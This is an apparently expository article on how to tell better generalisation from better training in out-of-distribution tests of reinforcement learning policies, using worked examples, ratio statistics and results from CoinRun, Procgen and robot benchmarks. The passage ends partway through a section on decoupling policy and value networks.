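# Separating better generalisation from better training in out-of-distribution tests of policies

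## The question and the measures it turns on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts in a task and collects rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, which is the rule that picks an action based on what the system observes. A policy is usually a neural network and sometimes a program. The total reward it collects in one attempt at a task (an episode) is its return, and researchers normally report the average return over many episodes.

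For years, reinforcement learning researchers mostly tested policies on the same tasks they had trained them on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this habit with the rest of machine learning, where training and test data are separate, and note that the resulting policies often fail after slight changes to the task. Many researchers now also test on new tasks, and often report the result as a drop from the training score or as a fraction of it. Both numbers depend on how well the policy trained, which makes it hard to tell a policy that generalises better from one that only trained better.

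### Training levels and test levels

CoinRun is a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built for tests of this kind in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Touching any of the obstacles in between, some of which move, kills the character. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A generator builds each level from a number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. Researchers can therefore make as many levels as they like and know which ones a policy has trained on.

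The game later became part of Procgen, a set of 16 such games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. For the easy version of each game, they recommend training on 200 levels and testing on the full range of levels the generator can produce. The policy does no further learning during the test. This protocol is still in use. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on levels from 200 upwards.

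A policy can do well on its training levels by memorising them, especially when there are only 200. In the original CoinRun experiments, policies trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

Held-out levels, which are new levels from the same generator, are a fairly mild test because they differ from the training levels only as much as the training levels differ from each other. An out-of-distribution test is harsher and draws its tasks from a different distribution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) turned CoinRun into such a test by changing only the coin's position. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, as usual, and in the test they placed it at random. Their policy still dodged the obstacles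 competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Held-out levels could not have exposed this, because the coin is at the right-hand end of those too.

A respectable test score can hide the same failure. In a later paper on the displaced coin, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard policy got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline that got it 55.5% of the time. The policy ran right rather than towards the coin, which was often in its path.

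Held-out levels from the training distribution are on average about as hard as the training levels, unless the training sample is unusual. Tasks from a different distribution may be harder or easier for any policy, and some of the change in score will then come from the tasks themselves. Partly for this reason, some studies test policies both inside and outside the training distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for instance, uses separate sets of tasks for training, for testing inside the training range and for testing outside it.

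### One formula for both scores

Kirk and colleagues describe all of these tests as contextual Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard description of one task, consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the reward for each step and the probability of each starting state. The contextual version adds a context, which stays fixed for a whole episode and determines which task the policy faces. In Procgen the context is the level seed. In a simulated robot task it could be the friction of the floor or the angle of the camera.

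The score of a policy on a whole collection of tasks is its expected return, averaged over contexts:

$$R(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, M_c)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $M$ is the collection of tasks, $M_c$ is the task that context $c$ picks out, and $p(c)$ is the probability of drawing $c$. Training and testing differ only in $p(c)$. In Procgen, $p(c)$ is uniform over 200 seeds in training and over all seeds in testing. In an out-of-distribution test, $p(c)$ gives weight to contexts outside the range that the training tasks were drawn from.

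The training score, S, is the value of this formula on the training tasks, and the test score, T, is its value on the test tasks. If tasks can only succeed or fail, both scores are success rates. The generalisation gap, G, is S − T. The retained fraction is T / S, and the relative drop is 1 − T / S.

Researchers use "generalisation" for different measures in this family, which causes a good deal of confusion. Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, define their generalisation score as the average reward on new environments, which is T alone. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, calls the gap the field's "headline transfer metric". The robot benchmark *EBench* (2026) treats a smaller gap as a sign of better transfer to new tasks. Kirk and colleagues also take a smaller gap to mean better generalisation, but only "for a given level of training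 performance".

### Why a weak policy can look robust

Dropping that condition can give absurd results. The table shows two invented pairs of policies, scored out of 100. The last column assumes that random play scores 15 on both the training and the test tasks.

| | S | T | Gap (S − T) | Retained fraction (T / S) | Fraction retained after subtracting 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, policy A | 90 | 54 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
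| First pair, policy B | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second pair, policy A | 90 | 63 | 27 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Second pair, policy B | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the first pair, A scores more than three times as much as B on the new tasks, so anyone who wanted those tasks done would choose A. Yet B looks more robust by both measures, because it loses 4 points where A loses 36 and keeps 80% of its training score where A keeps 60%. B had few points to lose because it learned little in training.

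In the extreme case, a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, as Kirk and colleagues point out. Cobbe and colleagues noted a milder version in their first Procgen results, where the gap in some games was small only because the training and test scores were both poor. The retained fraction has the same weakness. Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, use it to study forgetting by retesting policies on tasks from earlier in training, and they warn that it "measures nothing" for a task the policy never learned. One of their stripped-down agents had barely learned a pole-balancing task when its training on it ended, with an average return of 71, but it later scored 144.8 on the same task, giving a retained fraction of about two.

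Subtracting the score expected by chance from both scores partly corrects this problem. This random floor, F, is the score of a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random, measured on the same tasks in the same way. The floor-adjusted fraction is then (T − F) / (S − F). *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) includes this correction in its measure of performance change. With a floor of 15, policy B scored 5 points above chance in training and kept 1 of them, a fraction of 0.20. Policy A scored 75 points above chance and kept 39, a fraction of 0.52, so the order of the two policies is reversed.

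Real results show the same pattern as the invented numbers, though less extremely. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen ready-trained robot policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair began identically, but in one of them something changed partway through, such as the position of the target or the camera. The success rate on the undisturbed runs serves as S here, although it is not a score on the training tasks. A policy called SmolVLA fell from 26.1% to 15.0%, the smallest loss in percentage points of all fourteen. But after the change it also failed on 56.1% of the cases it had solved undisturbed, the largest share of any policy. MolmoAct2 fell further in points, from 80.3% to 66.9%, but failed on only 20.8% of the cases it had solved undisturbed, the smallest share. SmolVLA therefore ranks as the most robust policy by points lost and the least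 robust by share of successes lost. On one group of tasks it succeeded only 0.4% of the time even without a disturbance, so its score there could hardly fall.

### The comparison at equal training score

The second pair in the table is harder to judge and probably closer to most published comparisons. Both policies are competent. Subtracting the floor changes little, and B still retains more than A, but A scores higher on the new tasks, 63 to 48.

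According to Kirk and colleagues, a new method can raise the test score by raising the training score while the gap between the two stays the same, by shrinking the gap while the training score stays the same, or by doing some of each. Policy A's lead over B on the test comes entirely from its higher training score. A starts 30 points ahead in training and then loses 15 points more than B between training and test, so the scores do not support the claim that A generalises better.

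The useful question is therefore whether A would still lead on the test tasks if both policies had the same training score. A comparison that meets this condition is a matched comparison. The four scores in the table are not enough to make one, because they don't include a test score for B's method at a higher training score. Suppose B trains for longer and also reaches 90. If it still retains 0.80 of its training score, it will score 72 on the test and beat A. If the extra 30 points come entirely from memorising the training levels, it will stay at 48 and A will still lead. Both outcomes are possible, and finding out which one occurs requires an experiment.

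A has certainly shown better trainability, meaning that its method reaches a higher training score within a given training budget. Trainability is worth having, but it is different from generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues made this distinction in the original CoinRun paper, where they warned that well-chosen training settings may speed up learning but are less likely to improve generalisation. The two are still easy to confuse. In the Procgen experiments, larger neural networks learned faster and scored higher on held-out levels. The smallest network almost completely failed to train, so its poor score on held-out levels is weak evidence about how well that design generalises.

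Unmatched scores are more informative when the order of the policies reverses between training and test. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), a navigation policy that learned by imitating demonstrations (behaviour cloning) beat one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by 13% on the training tasks, on a measure that rewards short routes. The PPO policy won on unseen tasks. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the robot policy FastWAM beats another, π0.5, by 97.8% to 93.3% on the standard tasks but loses by 70.1% to 73.8% when conditions shift during a run. A higher training score cannot explain these reversals, because the policy that won under the new conditions had the lower training score. A reversal is still weaker evidence than a matched comparison, because the losing policy might have done better on the new tasks earlier in its training, before it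 began to overfit.

Someone choosing a policy to deploy on the test tasks, or on very similar ones, needs only the test score and should take policy A in both pairs, whether A's lead comes from better training or better generalisation. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main metric, with the gap as a supplement.

Someone explaining why a method works does need the answer, because the two explanations lead to different next steps. If A's lead in the second pair disappears at equal training scores, A's method makes training easier, and the obvious next step is to try a larger budget or a better training algorithm for B. If the lead remains, something about the method itself helps on new tasks, and it makes sense to look for it.

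The choice is hardest for someone who will deploy the policy on tasks unlike those in either set. Kirk and colleagues suggest that such a person may reasonably prefer the policy with the smaller gap, even if its test score is lower, because it gives more assurance that performance in use will be close to performance in training. That could be a sensible reason to choose B from the second pair, but in the first pair the same reasoning would select a policy barely better than random play.

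## What differences and fractions can and cannot show

The four scores from a comparison of two policies seem at first to contain a way of separating better training from better generalisation. Since the gap is G = S − T, every test score is a training score minus a gap. For two policies A and B, this gives

$$T_A - T_B = (S_A - S_B) - (G_A - G_B)$$

In the second invented pair (90 and 63 for A, 60 and 48 for B), A leads by 30 points in training but by only 15 on the test, because its drop from training to test is 15 points larger. This arithmetic does not establish that the 30 points are the effect of better training or that the 15-point difference in drops is the effect of worse generalisation.

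### Why the equation does not separate causes

The equation follows from the definition of the gap, so it holds for any four numbers. Reading it causally requires assuming that A's gap would still have been 27 points if A had trained less well. Kirk and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning researchers who are not studying generalisation tend to assume implicitly that the gap stays the same as training improves. If that were true, each extra point in training would add one point on the test.

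Keshari found a clear exception in Heist, a Procgen game that gives a score of 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise. Policies from short training runs averaged 4.42 on their training levels and 2.88 on held-out levels. Longer runs, which also used more parallel copies of the game, reached 6.94 and 3.00. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94, while the held-out score stayed close to the 3.15 from random play. The gap widened only because the policies got better at their training levels. They got no worse at new levels, yet by the equation the longer runs gained 2.52 points from better training and lost 2.40 to worse generalisation. In Starpilot, another Procgen game, Keshari traced a difference in gap between two network designs entirely to their training scores.

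A weak policy, on the other hand, has little room for a gap. Suppose random play scores F on both the training and the test tasks, and that a policy does at least as well as chance on the test, so that T ≥ F. Then

$$G = S - T \le S - F$$

If F is 15, a policy with a training score of 20 can have a gap of at most 5 points, while one with a training score of 90 can have a gap of up to 75. Under the same condition, the retained fraction is at least F / S, so the weak policy will keep at least 75% of its training score whatever it has learned, while the strong one could keep as little as 17%.

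This limit depends on both conditions. If random play scores differently on the two sets of tasks, as it did in Heist (3.54 on the training levels), the largest possible gap is S minus the floor on the test tasks. If the policy does worse than chance, the gap can exceed the limit. For instance, a policy that has learned to head for the wrong place may miss a goal that random play sometimes reaches.

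### When all policies lie on one line

To see what the retained fraction does, imagine a large set of policies, some barely trained and some very well trained, whose scores all lie on one straight line:

$$T = a + bS$$

Any two of these policies with the same training score also have the same test score, so a matched comparison would never find that one generalises better than another. A measure of generalisation that was independent of training would give all of them the same value. Dividing the equation by S shows that the retained fraction does so only if a is zero:

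$$\frac{T}{S} = b + \frac{a}{S}$$

The gap on the same line is (1 − b)S − a, which grows with the training score S whenever b is below 1. The table gives both measures for two invented lines, one with a positive intercept and one with a negative one.

| Line | S | T | Gap | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 + 0.5S | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.70 |
| | 90 | 55 | 35 | 0.61 |
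| T = −10 + 0.9S | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |
| | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.70 |
| | 90 | 71 | 19 | 0.79 |

When the intercept is positive, weak policies retain a larger fraction of their performance, so a reader could easily conclude that extra training makes policies brittle. When it is negative, strong policies retain a larger fraction, which could suggest that extra training makes policies robust. In the negative case, the strongest policy also has the largest gap, so the difference and the fraction support opposite conclusions.

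Physiologists have known about this problem for decades because they often divide measurements by body size. Franz (2007) recounts in *Ratios* how J. M. Tanner showed in 1949 that the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat rises with body weight along a line with a positive intercept. Doctors were using the average ratio of volume to weight as their standard, so the average light person came out above the standard and the average heavy person below it. Tanner concluded that many patients with apparently abnormal values may have had "no more formidable a disease than statistical artefact". *Mathematical Model for the Contribution of Individual Organs to Non-Zero Y-Intercepts* likewise points out that dividing energy use by body mass makes heavier people appear to have slow metabolisms whenever the intercept is positive.

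Researchers still normalise measurements by dividing one by another. Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*, checked this practice against data from more than 25,000 mice and found that heart weight was far from proportional to body weight. They also simulated two groups in which a second measurement equals 30 plus 1.5 times a first, apart from random noise. The first measurement averages 35 in one group and 30 in the other. Dividing the second measurement by the first gives about 2.36 and 2.50, so the groups appear to differ even though the relationship between the measurements is the same in both.

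The intercept for success rates need not be zero, even though a policy that never succeeds in training will presumably never succeed on harder tasks either. As Franz points out in answer to a similar objection, a relationship can be straight over the measured range and bend outside it. A car, for example, burns a disproportionate amount of fuel on short trips, so comparing one car's fuel economy on short trips with another's on long ones would be wrong. The intercept describes the line through the policies that researchers tested, and no policy needs to lie at that point.

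### What subtracting the random floor corrects

Random play is one source of a positive intercept. If it scores F on both sets of tasks, and the line passes through that point, then F = a + bF, which means that a = (1 − b)F. Subtracting F from both sides of the line's equation gives

$$T - F = b(S - F)$$

The floor-adjusted fraction, (T − F) / (S − F), therefore equals b for every policy above the floor. If F is 20, the line T = 10 + 0.5S passes through the random point. A policy with a training score of 90 and a test score of 55 then keeps 35 of its 70 points above chance, and one with scores of 50 and 35 keeps 15 of 30, so both have a fraction of 0.5. The policy with a training score of 20, which seemed perfectly robust, is no better than random play, so its floor-adjusted fraction is undefined. If the two sets have different floors, the same argument works after subtracting each set's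 floor from its scores.

The correction fails when the line misses the random point. The adjusted fraction is then

$$\frac{T - F}{S - F} = b + \frac{a - (1 - b)F}{S - F}$$

and the last term still varies with the training score. This is likely to be common in robotics, where random movements almost never complete a task. F is then about zero and subtracting it changes nothing, but the intercept can be well below zero if the test tasks demand a level of skill that weak policies lack. SmolVLA and MolmoAct2, two of the robot policies in the LIBERO-MAX tests, fit this description. The line through their two pairs of scores has a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of about −10. SmolVLA retained 57% of its score and MolmoAct2 83%, which is the difference one would expect if both policies lay on a single line. Two points always lie on some line, of course, so this does not show that they generalise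 equally well. It shows that the retained fractions cannot settle the question.

Another remedy is to subtract the fitted intercept from the test score before dividing by the training score, since (T − a) / S also equals b for policies on the line. *Analytical approaches to account for muscle size when evaluating strength* reports that some researchers have found this effective for ratios of strength to muscle size, while others have found that the adjusted ratio still depends on the denominator. This remedy also requires enough policies to fit a line, and with that many, it is simpler to compare each policy's test score with the line directly, as studies of effective robustness do.

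### Where the reward scale puts zero

A fraction also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which in many games is an arbitrary choice. Adding the same constant to the return of every episode, such as a fixed bonus or fee for taking part, does not change which policy is best. (Adding a constant at every time step could change the best policy, because it would reward or penalise long episodes.) The gaps and the ranking on the test tasks also stay the same, but the retained fractions can change drastically, as the table shows for policies A and B.

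| Constant added | A: training, test | A: fraction | B: training, test | B: fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, 63 | 0.70 | 60, 48 | 0.80 |
| +100 | 190, 163 | 0.86 | 160, 148 | 0.93 |
| −40 | 50, 23 | 0.46 | 20, 8 | 0.40 |
| −70 | 20, −7 | −0.35 | −10, −22 | 2.20 |

A bonus of 100 makes both policies look more robust. A fee of 40 reverses their order, so that A retains a larger fraction than B. With a fee of 70, B still loses 12 points on the new tasks, but its training score is negative, so its fraction is 2.20 and its score appears to have more than doubled. With a fee of 60, B's fraction would be undefined because its training score would be zero.

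Scores can fall below zero. Random play in the Procgen game Fruitbot averages −2.66 on held-out levels in Keshari's measurements, so a policy improving from there may pass through zero. The floor-adjusted fraction avoids the problem because a constant added to every score shifts the floor by the same amount and cancels out. Success rates mostly avoid it too, since zero successes has a fixed meaning, although they can still lie on a line that misses the origin.

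### Estimating a fraction from a few training runs

In practice, researchers estimate the scores from a few training runs with different random seeds. They can then divide the average test score by the average training score, or calculate a fraction for each run and average the fractions. The two results may differ considerably. Suppose three runs have training scores of 90, 80 and 10 and test scores of 54, 48 and 10. The two successful runs each retain 0.60 of their training score, and the failed run, which learned almost nothing, retains 1.00. The ratio of the averages is 112 / 180, or 0.62, while the average of the ratios is 0.73 because it counts the failed run as much as each of the others.

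Franz calls the average of ratios the "index method" and advises against it unless the denominators stay well away from zero and the numerators vary more as the denominators grow. In simulations with normally distributed data, the method gave biased and highly variable estimates. Its confidence intervals became less accurate with larger samples, probably because they narrowed around the wrong value. Trimming the most extreme ratios reduced the variability but not the bias. When a benchmark contains several games with different reward scales, averaging raw returns across games makes little sense, so some averaging of ratios is hard to avoid. It is safer to take the ratio of averages within each game, then average those ratios across games.

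*Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (Qiu, Yang and Cygan, 2026) illustrates both the choice of averaging method and the danger of small denominators. Qiu and colleagues trained controllers for 100 simulated robot bodies to walk on flat ground. Standard training ended an episode when the robot's torso fell below 20% of its starting height, while the other training rule never ended an episode because of a fall. The paper defines "retention" as the reward after training without fall resets divided by the reward after standard training. Retention differs from the retained fraction T / S because both rewards come from the same walking task and only the training rule changes, but it raises the same statistical issues. For the 41 bodies that had evolved on flat ground, the average of the individual retention values is 0.55, while the ratio of the group's average rewards is 0.60. Qiu and colleagues state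 which of the two they report.

Qiu and colleagues' main ratios are reliable because the denominators stay well above zero. The lowest reward in any denominator is 0.789, compared with group averages between 2.3 and 2.7. They also scored the same controllers under a stricter rule, which ended an episode once the torso dropped below half its starting height. Under that rule, rewards after standard training approached zero for many bodies, so they treat the resulting ratios as diagnostic only. In a separate check on 24 bodies, which used a different pair of training rules, they had decided in advance to require a denominator above 0.05, and they excluded one body whose reward was not positive.

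They also tested whether a body's sensitivity to the training rule just reflected how well it walked overall. They measured sensitivity as the difference in reward between training with strict fall resets and training with none. Reward after standard training explained only 11% of the variation in this difference, whereas five features of the body's structure, such as its height and number of limbs, explained 46%. A similar check would be useful in any study that compares drops or fractions across policies of unequal strength.

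A fraction also needs a confidence interval, and Franz recommends a method that Edgar Fieller devised in 1940. It tests every possible value ρ of the true ratio. If ρ is correct, the average test score minus ρ times the average training score should be zero apart from sampling error. Dividing that difference by its standard error gives

$$t(\rho) = \frac{\bar{T} - \rho\bar{S}}{\sqrt{s_T^2 - 2\rho s_{ST} + \rho^2 s_S^2}}$$

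where $s_T^2$ and $s_S^2$ are the estimated variances of the two averages and $s_{ST}$ is their covariance. The interval contains every ρ for which this value is small enough to be consistent with chance. If the average training score is not significantly different from zero, the interval has no finite limits, because the data are compatible with arbitrarily large ratios. Methods that always produce finite limits can therefore be badly overconfident. In one published example that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the alternatives all gave limits below 10.

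The bootstrap is easier to apply. Researchers draw runs from their sample at random, with replacement, and recalculate the ratio of averages many times. They must keep each run's training and test scores together. Franz found that this works well when the denominator is clearly different from zero, which for a 95% interval means that its standard error is less than about a third of its average. With fewer than 15 pairs, the intervals were slightly too narrow. Many reinforcement learning studies have far fewer than 15 runs. With three runs, there are only ten different samples to draw, so researchers can learn little about the variation between seeds however many times they resample.

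The floor-adjusted fraction makes the estimation problem worse for weak policies, because its denominator shrinks to zero as the training score approaches the floor. For the weak policy with scores of 20 and 16 and a floor of 15, an error of 2 points in the training score would move the raw fraction from 0.80 to between 0.73 and 0.89. The same error would move the floor-adjusted fraction from 0.20 to between 0.14 and 0.33, a proportionally much larger change. The floor is also an estimate, and an error in it affects both the numerator and the denominator. The adjustment removes a bias in favour of weak policies but leaves their fractions very uncertain.

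Leaving out the runs that failed to train removes the worst denominators, but it also changes what is being compared. Suppose seven of ten runs of method A reach 90 in training and 54 on the test, while the other three get stuck at 10 on both. All ten runs of method B reach 70 in training and 49 on the test. A leads on the test by 54 to 49 if its failed runs are left out, but its average drops to 40.8, below B's, if they are included. Leaving them out compares A when training succeeds with B as it normally performs.

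Excluding runs because their ratios look unstable is also statistically unsafe. Franz notes that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is finite, the true confidence level of the published intervals can be arbitrarily low. If some runs must be excluded, researchers should set the threshold before looking at the test scores, as Qiu and colleagues did for their denominators. They should also report the number of excluded runs and the average test score across all runs.

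### A reference trained on the test tasks

All of these measures compare a policy's test score with its own training score, and none shows how hard the test tasks are. For that, a study needs an upper reference, the score that a policy reaches on the test tasks when it has trained on tasks of that kind. Call this score U. The gap then has two parts:

$$S - T = (S - U) + (U - T)$$

Suppose a policy scores 90 in training and 54 on the test. If U is 60, then 30 of the 36 lost points reflect harder tasks, at least for this learning method and budget, and the other 6 reflect a failure to transfer what the policy learned. If U is 90, the test tasks are no harder to learn than the training tasks, and the failure to transfer accounts for the whole gap. Ideally, the reference policy trains on a separate sample of tasks from the test distribution, because otherwise it can memorise the test tasks and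 inflate U.

Researchers have used several versions of this reference. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) compare a general policy with specialists that were each trained on one context, and call the general policy's shortfall the "optimality gap". In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), language models trained by reinforcement learning on the training questions did almost as well on the test questions as models trained directly on the test questions. This suggested that the two sets of questions were too similar for the test to be demanding.

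*Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning* (Atanov, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combines a lower and an upper reference for computer vision. The lower one is the best constant guess that ignores the image, and the upper one is a network trained from scratch on a large amount of data for the target task. The paper rescales each model's error so that the constant guess scores 1 and the upper reference scores 0. The equivalent for returns, reversed so that higher is better, is (T − F) / (U − F), with the floor F measured on the test tasks. Adding a constant to all returns, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change this value.

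This measure has a more stable denominator than the retained fraction, because U − F does not depend on how well the policy under test has trained. But when all policies share one reference, the measure is only the test score on a different scale, so a policy that trained better will still tend to score higher. Giving each method its own reference does not remove this confound, since a method that trains badly will probably also have a low U, which again makes the denominator small. The upper reference is therefore useful mainly for judging how hard the test is.

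The upper reference, U, is not always available either. Atanov and colleagues could not estimate it well for one small image dataset, because there was too little data to train a strong reference. In reinforcement learning, the test tasks may also be so difficult that a policy trained on them from the start makes no progress, while one that began on easier tasks succeeds. U would then be lower than T, so it would not be an upper limit.

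### Choosing between the gap and the test score

Kirk and colleagues put the test score first, but they also see reasons to measure the gap between training and test scores. Reinforcement learning benchmarks often look nothing like the intended application, and results on them depend heavily on tuning and on the particular task. A researcher may therefore want to know how well a method generalises regardless of how well it trained. Discussing supervised learning, where models learn from labelled examples, they add that a method may be worth pursuing even if it narrows the gap only by lowering the training score. Someone could later combine it with a method that improves training, provided the two do not interfere.

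That hope may be wrong, because a smaller gap alone does not show that the method has changed the line T = 10 + 0.5S. The method may only have moved the policy down the line, say from a training score of 90 to one of 50, which shrinks the gap from 35 points to 15. Improving the training again would then move the policy back up the line and return the gap to 35. Combining the method with better training helps only if the method has also changed the line.

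Kirk and colleagues point out that random policies have a near-zero gap, and that the size of a gap may mean little if rewards are not comparable between the training and test tasks. In that case, the gap can only be used to compare algorithms with each other. They also doubt that any single measure could track progress across such a broad set of problems, because improving generalisation in some settings may harm it in others. They would prefer benchmarks for specific problems, such as visual distractions or sparse rewards.

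They would still use the gap to reassure people who need a predictable score, and to break ties between algorithms with very similar test scores. But if two policies have the same test score, the one with the smaller gap has the lower training score. Preferring it makes sense if the other policy's extra training points come from habits that could fail elsewhere, such as always running to the right in CoinRun. If the extra points come from harmless memorisation of the training levels, there is no reason to prefer either policy.

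## Training experiments that move one score without the other

Researchers cannot separate better training from better generalisation by any calculation on four final scores, so they have to change something about the training and see which scores rise or fall. They can vary the number of training levels, the length of training, the network or the learning algorithm. If the test score rises while the training score stays the same or falls, better training cannot explain the gain. If both scores rise, better training may explain the whole gain in the test score.

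Much of the best evidence comes from video game experiments dating from 2018 to 2024. The networks are small by today's standards, but several studies list both scores for every game or training set, so readers can make comparisons that the researchers did not.

### More training levels

In the original CoinRun experiments of 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply of new ones. Every policy trained with PPO for 256 million time steps. They compared Nature-CNN, a small network with three image-processing layers, to the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives average scores out of 100 over five repetitions.

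| Training levels | Small network: training, test | Deeper network: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5, 66.8 | 99.4, 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9, 70.5 | 99.2, 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7, 75.6 | 97.8, 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2, 87.6 | 98.0, 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9, 90.0 | 98.1, 98.3 |

Increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 16,000 raised the small network's test score on new levels by about 21 points and lowered its training score by about 10. The network could memorise 100 levels almost perfectly, but it had to learn something more general to handle 16,000.

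With 500 training levels, the deeper network led the shallower one by only 1.3 points in training but by 9.7 on the test, which is good evidence that it generalised better. With 16,000 levels it led by 8.8 points in training and 10.2 on the test, so better training could account for most of its test lead. An experiment run only with unlimited levels would have shown mainly that the deeper network was easier to train.

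Even the comparison at 500 levels has a weakness, because both training scores are close to 100%. A policy that reached 98% early and kept improving in ways the score doesn't measure would have the same score as one that had only just reached 98%. Matching policies on training score works better when the scores are well below the maximum.

CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins per level, avoids this problem. Policies trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 in training and 2.2 on the test, while those trained on 102,400 levels averaged 13.8 on both. The training scores were almost the same, but the policies trained on more levels scored about six times as high on new levels.

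The training score in this game fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to act as a curriculum, and that skills learned on some training levels help with others. Beyond 1,600 levels, the test score rose by 7.0 points and the training score by 5.6, so better generalisation is again hard to separate from better training. The policies had also not finished learning after their 2 billion training steps. A policy with unlimited levels needed about 6 billion to level off, at a score of 20.

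In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the Procgen games. They trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test scores. Past a certain number of levels, training scores rose along with test scores.

Another of their experiments raised the training score with almost no change in the test score. The game presented levels in a fixed order instead of drawing them at random, and the policy advanced each time it finished one. In most games, policies became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Keshari's 2026 results on Heist are a more recent example of the training score rising alone.

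### Learning speed under a fixed budget

Researchers usually give every method the same number of training steps, which favours methods that learn quickly even if they generalise no better. Suppose two methods both follow the line T = 10 + 0.5S, where S is the training score and T is the score on new tasks. Method B reaches a training score of 40 after 8 million steps and 70 after 16 million. Method A learns the same things twice as fast. If training stops at 8 million steps, A scores 70 in training and 45 on new tasks, while B scores 40 and 30. A's 15-point lead on new tasks is due entirely to its faster learning.

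More generally, if the test score is some function h of the training score and A learns twice as fast, then after n steps

$$T_A(n) - T_B(n) = h(S_B(2n)) - h(S_B(n))$$

This difference is positive whenever h increases between the two training scores. A researcher can detect the problem by saving both policies at intervals and plotting test score against training score instead of against time. In this example, the two methods would trace the same line.

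The organisers of a 2020 Procgen competition limited training to 8 million steps, although the benchmark's designers recommended 25 million for the easy version of each game and 200 million for the hard one. On the competition's forum, dipam_chakraborty asked how anyone could separate learning speed from generalisation if current algorithms could not reach the maximum training score within that limit. One of the designers conceded that the competition metrics "do somewhat favor sample efficiency over generalization", where sample efficiency means learning a lot from few training steps. The designer explained that the organisers would have preferred to train until performance stopped improving, but did not have the computing power.

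The creator also defended the compromise by arguing that Procgen policies constantly meet new situations, so learning quickly already requires some generalisation. This is a reasonable argument for the contest, but it doesn't help explain why a winning method won. Another contributor pointed out that a limit makes competitions fairer to people with little hardware. In an earlier contest, one team had trained for billions of steps.

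Training for longer removes the confound only if the methods end up with the same training score. The two CoinRun networks were still 7 points apart after 256 million steps on unlimited levels. Giving methods different budgets can be sensible, but it requires judging which method needs more time. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, for 512 million steps because dropout slowed learning. They trained policies with a penalty on large weights for only 256 million. Both techniques reduced the generalisation gap, and dropout reduced it less, but the difference between them might have been larger or smaller with equal budgets.

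### Separating the policy from the value estimate

Changing the algorithm can separate the two scores more clearly. PPO and similar algorithms learn both a policy and an estimate of how much reward is still to come, which they use to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The policy and the estimate usually share most of a network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this sharing causes overfitting.

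One example is a pair of levels from the Procgen game Ninja. Both open on essentially the same scene, and in both the right move is to go right. A standard policy finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and since later rewards count for less, the shorter level has a higher value. To predict that difference, the network has to recognise the level, for instance by its background colour, because the parts of the scene that matter for choosing a move are essentially the same. A policy that shares the network may then start to depend on the background too.

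Earlier research had found that giving the policy and the value estimate separate networks makes the policy learn far more slowly, with no sign of progress on many tasks, because the policy loses the useful training signal it gets from predicting value. In their method, DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would normally do. Advantages depend less on the remaining length of the level than values do. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network to discard information about which of two moments in an episode came first.

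They trained each method for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with ten runs per game, and reported scores as percentages of PPO's. The strongest competing method, PPG, is designed to learn quickly.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

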